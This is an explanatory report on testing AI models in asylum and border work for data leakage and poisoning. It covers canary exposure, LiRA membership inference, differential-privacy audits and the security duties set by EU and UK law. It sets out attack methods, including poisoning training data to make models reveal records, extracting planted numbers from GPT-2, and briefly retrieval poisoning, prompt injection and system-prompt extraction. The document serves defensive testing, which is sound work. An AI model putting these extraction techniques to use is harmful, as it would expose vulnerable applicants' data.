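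People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. Yet in 2017, *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* described almost all vendors as storing templates without special protection. Encryption helps, but *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) presents an attack on templates that stay encrypted even while the software compares them. The attack uses only the system's decision to accept or reject each attempt, so an agency should also limit how many attempts anyone can make.

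### Poisoning a model to make it leak

An attacker who can add training records may be able to make a model reveal more about other people's records. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the picture collection used in the spectral signature tests. A model normally labels a clear picture of a ship correctly whether or not it trained on that picture, so the attacker learns little from its answer. The researchers therefore added copies of each picture they were investigating, all with the same wrong label. With 16 mislabelled copies of one ship picture in the training data, the model was at most 2.4% confident that the picture showed a ship if the correctly labelled original was absent, but up to 28.5% confident if it was present.

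Adding correctly labelled copies would not have worked, because the model would then have learned the picture whether or not the genuine record was in the training data. The attacker can detect the record only if its presence changes how the model behaves.

With eight mislabelled copies per picture, about 0.03% of the training set, the attack identified 59% of the targeted pictures that were in the data, up from 7% without poisoning. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that weren't. Detection increased most for the pictures that had been hardest to detect. With four copies each, the attack's success on them rose from 0.1% to 43%. An applicant therefore can't rely on a very ordinary story to hide their presence in the training data. Poisoning also made shadow models largely unnecessary, and training them is one of the most demanding parts of membership inference.

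The researchers also hid six-digit numbers in text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. An attacker who had shadow models but added no poison needed up to 9,018 guesses to find half of the numbers. This fell to 230 guesses when the attacker chose the words before the number and also added those words to the training data 64 times with a false ending. An attacker would struggle to choose the words before somebody else's secret. When the attacker could only add false endings, the poison cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5. That attack still helped when the attacker knew only the last eight tokens before the secret.

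A persecuting state that knew part of an activist's story could attempt something similar by sending people to claim asylum with the same story but different names for the person who helped them escape. It could then query a model fine-tuned on the interviews to find the real name. The attack would be difficult because the state would need several of these interviews in the training data and a way to query the model. Nobody appears to have tested it on interviews.

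Tests for poisoning and leaks should therefore overlap. When testers train copies of a model to measure the effect of poisoned records, they can also plant canaries, the invented applicants described earlier, in the training data. They should train some copies with the canaries and some without, then repeat both with poisoned records aimed at the canaries. If the poisoned records make the canaries easier to detect or extract, the agency has a privacy problem that separate tests could miss, because the summaries might all look normal and a leak test on the clean model might find nothing.

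## How do you measure how much a model leaks?

An attempt to extract a record either succeeds or fails, so a failure doesn't show how close the model came to revealing it. Three measurements are more informative. Canary exposure shows how highly a model ranks a planted secret among the alternatives. A membership test shows how reliably an attacker could tell whose records were in the training data. A differential privacy audit converts the results of such a test into a number that testers can compare with a mathematical guarantee.

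### Canary exposure

Suppose an agency has fine-tuned a summariser on case files and wants to know whether the model memorises case numbers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a test that would work like this:

1. Choose a fixed phrase, such as "The case number is", and follow it with nine random digits.
2. Add this canary to the training data. Use several canaries with different numbers, and include some once and others ten or a hundred times.
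3. Train a copy of the model with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
4. Compute the probability that the copy gives to each canary, and to the same phrase with every other nine-digit number. Rank them from most to least probable.
5. Compute the exposure of each canary:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the true one ranks first, its exposure is the maximum, log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

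A number that the model never trained on is equally likely to land at any rank, so it has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching k bits, or 1 in 32 for five bits. A tester who plants 32 canaries can therefore expect about one to reach five bits by luck, even if the model memorized none of them.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the measure to fine-tuned language models, points out that exposure depends on the set of alternatives. If an applicant could have supported any of eight parties, the maximum is three bits, and a score of three means an attacker's first guess would be right. For a nine-digit case number, the same score means the attacker would try about 125 million wrong numbers before the right one. Testers should report the maximum next to the score.

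Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If 10 of 10,000 sampled numbers are more probable than the canary, its exposure is about 10 bits. If none are, testers can conclude only that its exposure is probably above about 13 bits. Carlini and colleagues then fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated, which can produce estimates slightly above the true maximum exposure.

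A model may not output a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first out of a billion and began with a 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. A curious user would probably have got a wrong number, though an attacker who could read the model's probabilities would have found the right one.

Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once in a billion word sequences left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10 bits. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that appeared four times. An agency that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand interviews is closer to the case of the translation model, although both experiments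 used older and much smaller models than today's.

Carlini and colleagues also trained two models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy. From one, they could extract a canary that had appeared nine times, while the other memorised far less. An agency may therefore be able to reduce memorisation just by choosing better settings, but it has to measure exposure to find them.

### Testing who was in the data

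The usual benchmark for membership tests is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It relies on the comparison between shadow models described earlier. For a dialect recogniser, a tester would follow these steps:

1. Collect recordings like those in the target's training data. Train 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the recordings, so that every recording is in the training data of 128 models and missing from the other 128.
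2. Note how confident each shadow model is in the correct label for a given recording. Call this confidence p and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 100%, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Compute the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the recording (μ₁ and σ₁²) and for those that didn't (μ₀ and σ₀²).
4. Find φ for the target model, and compare the heights of the two bell curves N at that value:

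Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²)

5. Flag the recording as part of the training data if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target is 99% confident about two recordings, so φ is 4.6 for both (the figures are invented). The first is a clear recording of a common dialect. Shadow models that trained on it average 4.8 and the others 4.4, with the same spread, so Λ is 1 and an attacker can't tell from the target's confidence whether it trained on the recording. The second is a recording of a rare dialect. Shadow models that trained on it average 4.4, but the others average only 0.4, which is a confidence of 60%. If the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, Λ is over 6,000, and an attacker could be nearly certain that the target trained on this speaker's recording.

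The same 256 shadow models can be used to test every recording, because each recording is missing from the training data of half of them. Carlini and colleagues trained a small image classifier in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only shadow models that didn't train on the recording being tested. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

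### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose we run two membership tests on the same 10,000 people, half of whom are in the training data. The first is always right about ten particular people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but a persecuting state could act on the first test's ten reliable answers and could do almost nothing with the second test. Carlini and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that testers should report the share of members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

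Their results for an image classifier show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every record on which the model's error is low | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Judges only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack in the top row has higher accuracy than the one below it, but most of its success came from recognising pictures that were not in the training data. Of the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were.

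Measuring such a low rate takes many records that the model didn't train on. If a test flags none of 500 excluded records, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 excluded records with no false alarms. An agency with 5,000 interviews would have to keep most of them out of training or write many fictional ones.

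In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated LiRA's strength. The attack became much weaker when they trained the target model with standard methods for preventing overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new ones. LiRA was also wrong more often when it identified someone as a member if members made up 10% or less of the people tested and the attacker had to set the threshold using shadow models alone. A real attacker would face both difficulties. An agency testing its own model knows who was in the data, so it can set a better threshold and measure leakage closer to the worst case.

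Jebreel and colleagues also found that the records LiRA flags at extremely low false positive rates change a lot from one training run to the next. An agency therefore can't assume that the remaining interviews are safe after running the test once and deleting the ones it flags. Ranking records by Λ gave more stable results, but a single run still didn't reliably identify the few most exposed records.

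### What differential privacy promises

Exposure and LiRA measure how well particular attacks work. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set with one record added or removed, and M a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

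P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 20 when ε is 3, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Carlini, Liu and colleagues describe protection as strong when ε is 1 and δ is smaller than one divided by the number of records. For 5,000 interviews, δ would have to be below 0.0002.

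Suppose a persecuting state thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain activist's interview is in the training data. If δ is 0, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, 17% when ε is 3, and 99.6% when ε is 10.

An agency also has to check what counts as one record. If an applicant's story appears in an interview, an appeal and a sister's interview, a guarantee with an ε of 1 per document allows an ε of up to 3 for all three together (again if δ is 0). A guarantee per person or per family would be more useful to applicants.

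### Turning test results into a lower bound

Developers prove an upper limit on ε from the design of their training method. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the code, such as adding too little noise. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how to audit the software libraries that developers use for this kind of training. An audit looks for a lower limit on ε, and if that is higher than the proven upper limit, something is wrong.

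The lower limit follows from the definition. Let D contain a canary and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the results that make a membership test flag the canary. Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the test's true positive rate (TPR) and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a second limit the same way from the cases the test doesn't flag, and uses the higher of the two.

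Suppose an agency trains 500 models with a canary and 500 without, and its test flags the canary in 100 of the first group and 5 of the second. The rates are 20% and 1%. If δ is close to zero, the estimate of ε is ln(0.20 / 0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0.

That estimate could be too high by luck, so auditors replace each rate with a cautious limit. The most common choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is calculated directly from coin-toss probabilities. If the true positive rate were really 16.6%, the test would flag 100 or more of 500 only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of flagging five or fewer if the false positive rate were really 2.3%. These limits give ln(0.166 / 0.023), or about 2.0, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least that high.

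If the developers had claimed an ε of 1, this result would contradict the claim and they should look for a bug. If they had claimed 8, the result would be consistent with the claim without confirming it, because a better attack might raise the lower limit above 8.

The limits are valid only if the auditor chooses the test's threshold in advance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that several well-known audits tried many thresholds on the same results and reported the highest ε. In simulations where the true ε was known, this practice overstated it in up to 19.4% of audits, when the error rate should have been at most 5%. A regulator who relied on such an audit could wrongly accuse a developer of breaking a privacy promise.

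When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the published results with valid methods, the lower limits fell by 5% to 93%. In the most extreme case, an average limit of 0.54 fell to 0.04. Part of the drop was because the valid methods are overcautious. The researchers suggest splitting the results into five parts, choosing a threshold on one part and computing the limit on the other four. The auditor repeats this for each part and keeps the highest limit, using a stricter confidence level to allow for the five attempts.

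### Auditing with one training run

Few agencies could train 1,000 models. Putting many canaries into one model is much cheaper, but the usual calculation requires independent results. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents a toolkit for privacy audits, notes that results from canaries in the same model are not independent. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a method that does not require independent results.

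The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and gives each canary a membership score. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, and makes no guess about the rest. If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than if each guess independently had this chance of being correct, even though all the canaries are in the same model.

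Suppose the agency starts with 1,000 canaries and guesses that the 105 with the highest scores were included, and 100 of those guesses are correct. If ε were 2.2, each guess would have at most a 90% chance of being right, and 100 or more correct guesses would happen less than 5% of the time. So the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is above 2.2. This is about the same as the earlier result, but it takes one training run instead of 1,000.

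Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 and found a lower limit of 1.8. The audit required access to the model's parameters throughout training, and the canaries lowered accuracy by less than 5%. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment at four privacy levels and found that correcting for this reduced the lower limits by 13% to 34%.

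Researchers have since tried to narrow the gap between the two limits. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger membership test, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easier to detect. These canaries gave clearly higher results than random ones when the proven limit was 10, but when it was 1, every kind of canary gave a lower limit close to zero, and results varied widely between runs. A one-run audit may therefore catch a badly broken system but miss one whose real ε is 2 instead of the promised 1.

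### How leakage tests go wrong

Some early membership studies made the mistake of comparing older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it. In the dataset that *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) examines, the articles from outside the training data were all written after 2023. An agency could easily repeat this mistake by training on interviews from 2020 to 2023 and testing with interviews from 2025, after a new war had begun.

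Testers can check whether the two groups differ in wording by using a simple program that counts words and never queries the model. If the program can tell the groups apart, the membership test may be detecting only those differences. *SoK* (2024) tried this on six datasets that researchers had put together after a model's release, and found strong differences between the groups in all six. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that never use the model can do far better than published attacks on the same data.

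The best solution is to set some interviews aside at random before training begins. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can work out an attack's false positive rate without a fair sample of excluded records, however good the attack is. For a finished model, Wang and colleagues use a copy saved partway through training. The members are texts used just before that point, and the non-members are texts from the same source used just after it. This requires the developers to publish the saved copy and the order of the training data, or at least to share them with the tester.

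Even with random selection, overlap between records can distort the results. Suppose an agency includes one sister's interview in the training data and excludes the other's, and both describe the same raid. If the test flags the excluded interview, the tester will count a false alarm, although the model has revealed something about the family. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out more generally that texts inside and outside the training data can overlap so much that the distinction becomes fuzzy.

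Another common fault is to rely on a weak attack. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a NIST challenge with genetic data in which two attacks were run on the same model to find members of its training set. The model had an ε of 200, so its privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, an attack that used a single signal found no members, while one that combined several found 31%. (These figures are rough because there were only 116 records.) A tester who had tried only the simpler attack might have declared the model safe. When ε was 10, neither attack found any members. Testers can guard against this mistake by first running their attack on a model that they have deliberately overtrained on a few records. If the attack finds no members there, its failure on the real model is not evidence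 that the real model is safe.

Canaries can also differ too much from the records they stand for. Carlini, Liu and colleagues recommend highly unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and ordinary-looking ones for estimating the average. A random case number tests whether the model memorises numbers, but may be a poor test of whether it memorises the story of an arrest. One of their models memorised random digits more readily than random words. A canary that appears once could also understate the risk to an applicant whose story recurs in an appeal and two relatives' interviews. An agency should therefore include whole fictional case files, repeated as often as the real ones and with the same mix of languages and nationalities.

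### What to do about a bad result

The easiest remedy is to remove duplicates, because repetition makes memorisation much more likely, as Noor and colleagues showed with planted addresses and phone numbers. An agency can delete repeated transcripts and cut long quotations from appeals. This doesn't protect someone whose record appears only once. In the translation experiment, a canary that appeared once in the training data was already 1,000 times as likely as chance.

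Methods that prevent overfitting also need few resources, but the evidence on them is mixed. They weakened LiRA in tests by Jebreel and colleagues. In *The Secret Sharer*, two such methods failed to stop a model from memorising its canary, as did storing the parameters less precisely. These results don't necessarily conflict, because preventing overfitting can make a model treat most training records like new ones, but a model can learn a random number, such as the one in a canary, only by memorising it.

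Differentially private training gives stronger protection. The usual method changes each training step in two ways. It shrinks any record's correction gᵢ that is longer than a limit c, and it adds random noise to the total:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · (Σ min(1, c / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ + noise)

Because no single correction can be longer than c, noise of about that size can hide whether any one record was there.

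Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested differential privacy on a small language model. When they trained the model without it, their canary had an estimated exposure of 31 bits and they could extract it. Differential privacy reduced the exposure to between 1.1 and 3.2 bits. Even a version with an ε of a billion, which guarantees nothing, left the canary almost undetectable. An agency might therefore get useful protection from a little noise, though it would be relying on tests with known attacks instead of a proof. Training with differential privacy took 10 to 100 times as long, and the model's prediction error rose from 1.17 to between 1.26 and 1.69, with the largest increase at the strictest setting.

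The agency can also decide not to train on case files. It should compare the fine-tuned summariser with an ordinary model given a well-written prompt, using the same fictional interviews. If the fine-tuned model is only slightly better, the agency has little reason to accept the risk. With the ordinary model, it also would not have to choose an ε, though it would still have to protect the interviews it supplies at the time of use.

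### The cost to small groups

Differentially private training tends to reduce accuracy most for people who are rare in the data. Suppose the method limits the correction each recording makes to the model to a length of 1, then adds noise with a typical size of 20 (invented figures). If 1,000 recordings of a common dialect all push the model in the same direction, their total of 1,000 is much larger than the noise. Ten recordings of a rare dialect can add up to only 10, so the noise may hide their effect. The limit also hurts rare cases because it shrinks the large corrections a model needs for cases it handles badly.

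*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found this effect in several tasks. Software that estimated gender and age from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and software that classified tweets by mood lost more on those in African-American English. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reported an experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an under-represented one. However, the smaller group did not always lose more in two other datasets in the same study, so an agency has to measure the effect on its own data.

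A small group may also get less privacy. The guarantee sets the same limit for everyone, but most records are safer than the limit requires, some much more so than others. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimated a separate ε for each record and found that groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker protection too. In a collection of face photographs grouped by race, the average ε was 35% higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

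An overall accuracy figure can hide such a loss. Suppose an agency tests a summariser on 5,000 interviews, 50 of them from applicants of a rare nationality. If privacy protection cuts the share of correct summaries for those 50 from 90% to 40% and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The agency should therefore report accuracy and leakage separately for each nationality, and write fictional interviews where it has too few real ones to test with.

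Leaving a small group's files out of training would protect those applicants from leaks through the model's parameters, but a model fine-tuned only on other people's cases might summarise theirs badly. Adding more noise could also make their summaries worse. If the tests show that either measure does this, the agency could handle those applicants' cases with a model that hasn't been trained on any case files, or have officials work from the full transcript.

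## What security testing does the law require?

European data protection law already requires agencies to protect applicants' data and, in most cases, to test whether the protection works. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require protection against poisoning, misleading inputs and leaks. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate, and the AI Act requirement may not cover a tool that summarises asylum interviews.

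### The attacks named in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as a company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system. An asylum agency that commissions its own dialect recogniser can be both provider and deployer.

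Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The provider must try to prevent these attacks, detect them, respond to them and limit the damage.

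The article doesn't define confidentiality attacks. Recital 76, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act, gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. The recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions weaknesses in the underlying computer systems, so an ordinary penetration test is still needed.

How far the article covers insiders is less clear. A caseworker who uses her own login to look for members of an opposition party is misusing her access, but she may not be an "unauthorised third party". The part of the article on confidentiality attacks doesn't repeat that phrase, so a court could still apply that part to her.

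Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before its first use, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". Each provider chooses its own metrics and thresholds, but must set them in advance and suit them to the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system.

### Which asylum and border tools are high-risk?

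Point 7 of Annex III lists four high-risk uses by or for public authorities:

- (a) polygraphs and similar tools
- (b) assessing the risk that a person poses, such as a security risk or a risk of irregular migration
- (c) helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence
- (d) detecting, recognising or identifying people, except for the verification of travel documents

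In *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the European Commission gives examples of how it interprets this list. The table applies those examples to the kinds of tool discussed so far.

| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Speech analysis that suggests an applicant's region of origin | High-risk under (c) |
| Software that flags named travellers as migration risks | High-risk under (b), even if the AI only produces group statistics and ordinary software applies them to individuals |
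| Live facial recognition that searches connected databases at a border crossing | High-risk under (d) |
| Morph detector used in deciding a visa or asylum application | High-risk under (c) |
| Morph detector used only to verify a travel document | Outside (d) |
| Neutral summaries of interviews | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Marking word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |

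The same morph detector can therefore be subject to Article 15(5) in a visa office but not at a border gate. The examples leave unclear whether a gate is only verifying a document when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

The exemption for summaries matters more. The AI Act doesn't bind the UK Home Office, but an EU asylum agency could build a tool much like the Home Office's summariser. The Commission would exempt that tool as long as it was intended only to produce neutral summaries. The tool would lose the exemption if it added things the applicant hadn't said, assessed credibility or related the applicant's statements to the law.

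The exemption depends on the tool's intended purpose. A planted instruction or a poisoned training set could make the summaries misleading without changing that purpose, so the provider would have no duty under Article 15(5) to test for such attacks. This looks like a serious gap, since an official who relies on the summary could overlook the same contradiction whether or not the tool is legally classed as high-risk.

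### Deadlines after the Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The new date is fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

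Article 111 gives older systems more time to comply, with a separate rule for AI components of the EU's large databases. *Relevance of the AI Act for the security and border management* (Ivanova) lists these databases, which include the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS, the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds asylum applicants' fingerprints. The Omnibus rewrote the general rule for older systems but did not change the one for databases. A timeline from FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, still shows the original deadline for these components, 31 December 2030.

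| AI system | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Goes into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Used by a public authority and already in service before 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Component of a listed EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

ETIAS is due to start in 2027, and these rules could, oddly, give its risk-screening software an earlier deadline if it starts later. Software that went into service in July 2027 would have until the end of 2030 to comply. As Article 111 is worded, software that started in October 2027 would apparently have to comply by August 2030, and software that started in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

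It is also unclear what counts as a significant change of design. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the extra time lasts only while the design stays the same. Replacing the language model behind a tool might not count as a significant change, but an agency would be wise to repeat its tests afterwards even if its lawyers decide the law doesn't require it.

Under the database rule, no provider of an older component has to meet Article 15(5) before the 2030 deadline, even though the databases hold records on millions of people. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls the rule a "total exemption" until then. That is a slight overstatement, because the Act's bans still apply and the EU must take the Act into account when it evaluates each database.

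### Who checks the provider?

The provider first decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. If it claims one, it must register the system and record its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. Statewatch objects that this process lets providers exempt their own systems from the safeguards.

If the system is high-risk, the provider then assesses whether it complies. Article 43 requires no outside assessor for the uses in point 7. Among the systems in Annex III, only certain biometric ones, such as those that identify people at a distance, may need one. A provider of such a biometric system can still do the assessment itself if it has fully applied the official standards. If it hasn't, and immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the public supervisor does the assessment.

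An agency that builds a tool on someone else's model also needs the supplier's help. Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the supplier will give the tool's provider. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. An agency could use the agreement to obtain poisoning tests that only someone with the model's parameters can run.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether asylum and border systems meet these requirements. Providers register most high-risk systems in a public EU database and include the instructions for use, which should give the tested level of cybersecurity. Asylum and border systems are registered without the instructions, in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. But public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through its supervisor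 if they need them for their work. For tools that EU agencies use, the supervisor is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. A tool that only a security service uses to vet asylum applicants could be outside the Act, but a risk-screening system that border guards also use for ordinary migration control should be covered because it is not used exclusively for those purposes.

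### What the draft standard would add

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, would turn the broad legal duty in Article 15(5) into specific tasks. (CENELEC works with CEN on electrical standards.) Providers don't have to use the standard. However, once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

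The draft standard has a chapter on testing, with separate parts on poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality. Other parts cover what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, which events should trigger a test, and how to combine several attacks in one test. A provider that had tested only for adversarial inputs would find it hard to claim it had followed the standard.

Some of the draft's definitions are broader than the wording of the Act. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, but the draft also includes poisoning of documents that a model retrieves, so a false report planted among an agency's country notes would count. The draft also covers prompt injection, and its definition of a confidentiality attack includes model inversion and attempts to extract a system's secret prompt.

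The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate, but it is unlikely to contain numerical limits for every kind of system and attack. The testing chapter is only about four pages long, and the part on acceptance criteria shares a page with the start of the next chapter. Providers may also substitute another technique for one that isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documentation.

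The draft standard does not cover ordinary computer security. A supplier could follow the whole standard and still store interview logs where too many employees can open them, so an agency needs to check that separately.

National standards bodies began reviewing the draft in May 2026. Germany's public consultation ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before the duties apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the usual final vote if the review goes well. Comments from the review would then wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

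The Omnibus repeats a rule that a high-risk system can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. The rule applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. An agency should therefore check whether the declaration covers poisoning and leaks from the model, or only matters such as passwords and software updates.

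### Data protection law already applies

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so interviews processed by an exempt summariser must still be kept secure. Which data protection law applies depends on who is processing the data and why.

| Law | Typical case | Security duty |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 32 | National asylum agency examining a claim | Measures appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether they work |
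| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 29 | Border police investigating smuggling | Measures appropriate to the risk, with a list of controls such as preventing unauthorised reading or copying |
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, Article 33 | EU agency handling administrative data | Much the same as the GDPR, including regular tests |

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to take account of the state of the art and the risk to the people concerned when choosing security measures. It doesn't mention membership inference or canaries, but an agency that has fine-tuned a model on asylum interviews would struggle to argue that testing its servers was enough, because researchers have shown for years that models can leak their training data. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, so the Home Office has a similar duty for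 its own tools.

Data protection law also covers insiders more clearly than Article 15(5) does. Under the GDPR, unauthorised access or disclosure is a security failure, whether by a foreign hacker or a caseworker who opens a file out of curiosity.

Security tests can create a data protection problem if they use real interview transcripts. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive data to find and correct bias when they can't do so with artificial or anonymous data. That permission doesn't cover security tests. An agency that wants to use real transcripts to attack a model needs another legal basis in data protection law, which is another reason to test with invented applicants.

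### When does a model count as anonymous?

Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer might argue that the law doesn't cover a trained model because the model contains only numbers. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took roughly this view of language models, arguing that merely storing one isn't processing personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said authorities should judge each model individually. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

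The Board suggests testing models against membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, repetition of training text, model inversion, and reconstruction attacks. It accepts that a model available only to a few employees may need different tests from one that anybody can download. For an asylum agency, the means "reasonably likely" to be used should include those available to a persecuting state.

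The Board calls the acceptable likelihood "insignificant" but doesn't give a number. If a membership test found 8% of the interviews in a model's training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly as LiRA did with pictures, the risk would be hard to call insignificant. A result of 0.2% would be harder to judge, because random guessing would find 0.1%. An agency would do better to treat a model trained on case files as personal data than to rely on arguing that the risk is insignificant.

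In November 2025, the EDPS published guidance for EU institutions on managing the risks of AI systems. It treats the disclosure of training data in a model's output as a security risk, alongside leaks through programming interfaces and breaches of stored data. The guidance would be relevant to the EU's asylum agency, which, according to Statewatch, is developing a tool to help identify applicants' nationality from their speech. It is meant to help institutions find and reduce risks, but following it doesn't prove that they comply with the law.

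### The UK and the United States

The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. One of its 13 principles covers testing. Under the code, developers should test systems before release, and the organisations that run them should test them again before use, preferably with independent specialists. Developers should also check that users can't work out non-public details of the training data from a model's outputs. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

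A government department could make the ETSI standard binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. The Home Office could do this without waiting for Parliament to pass an AI law. Unlike prEN 18282, the ETSI standard wasn't written to create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

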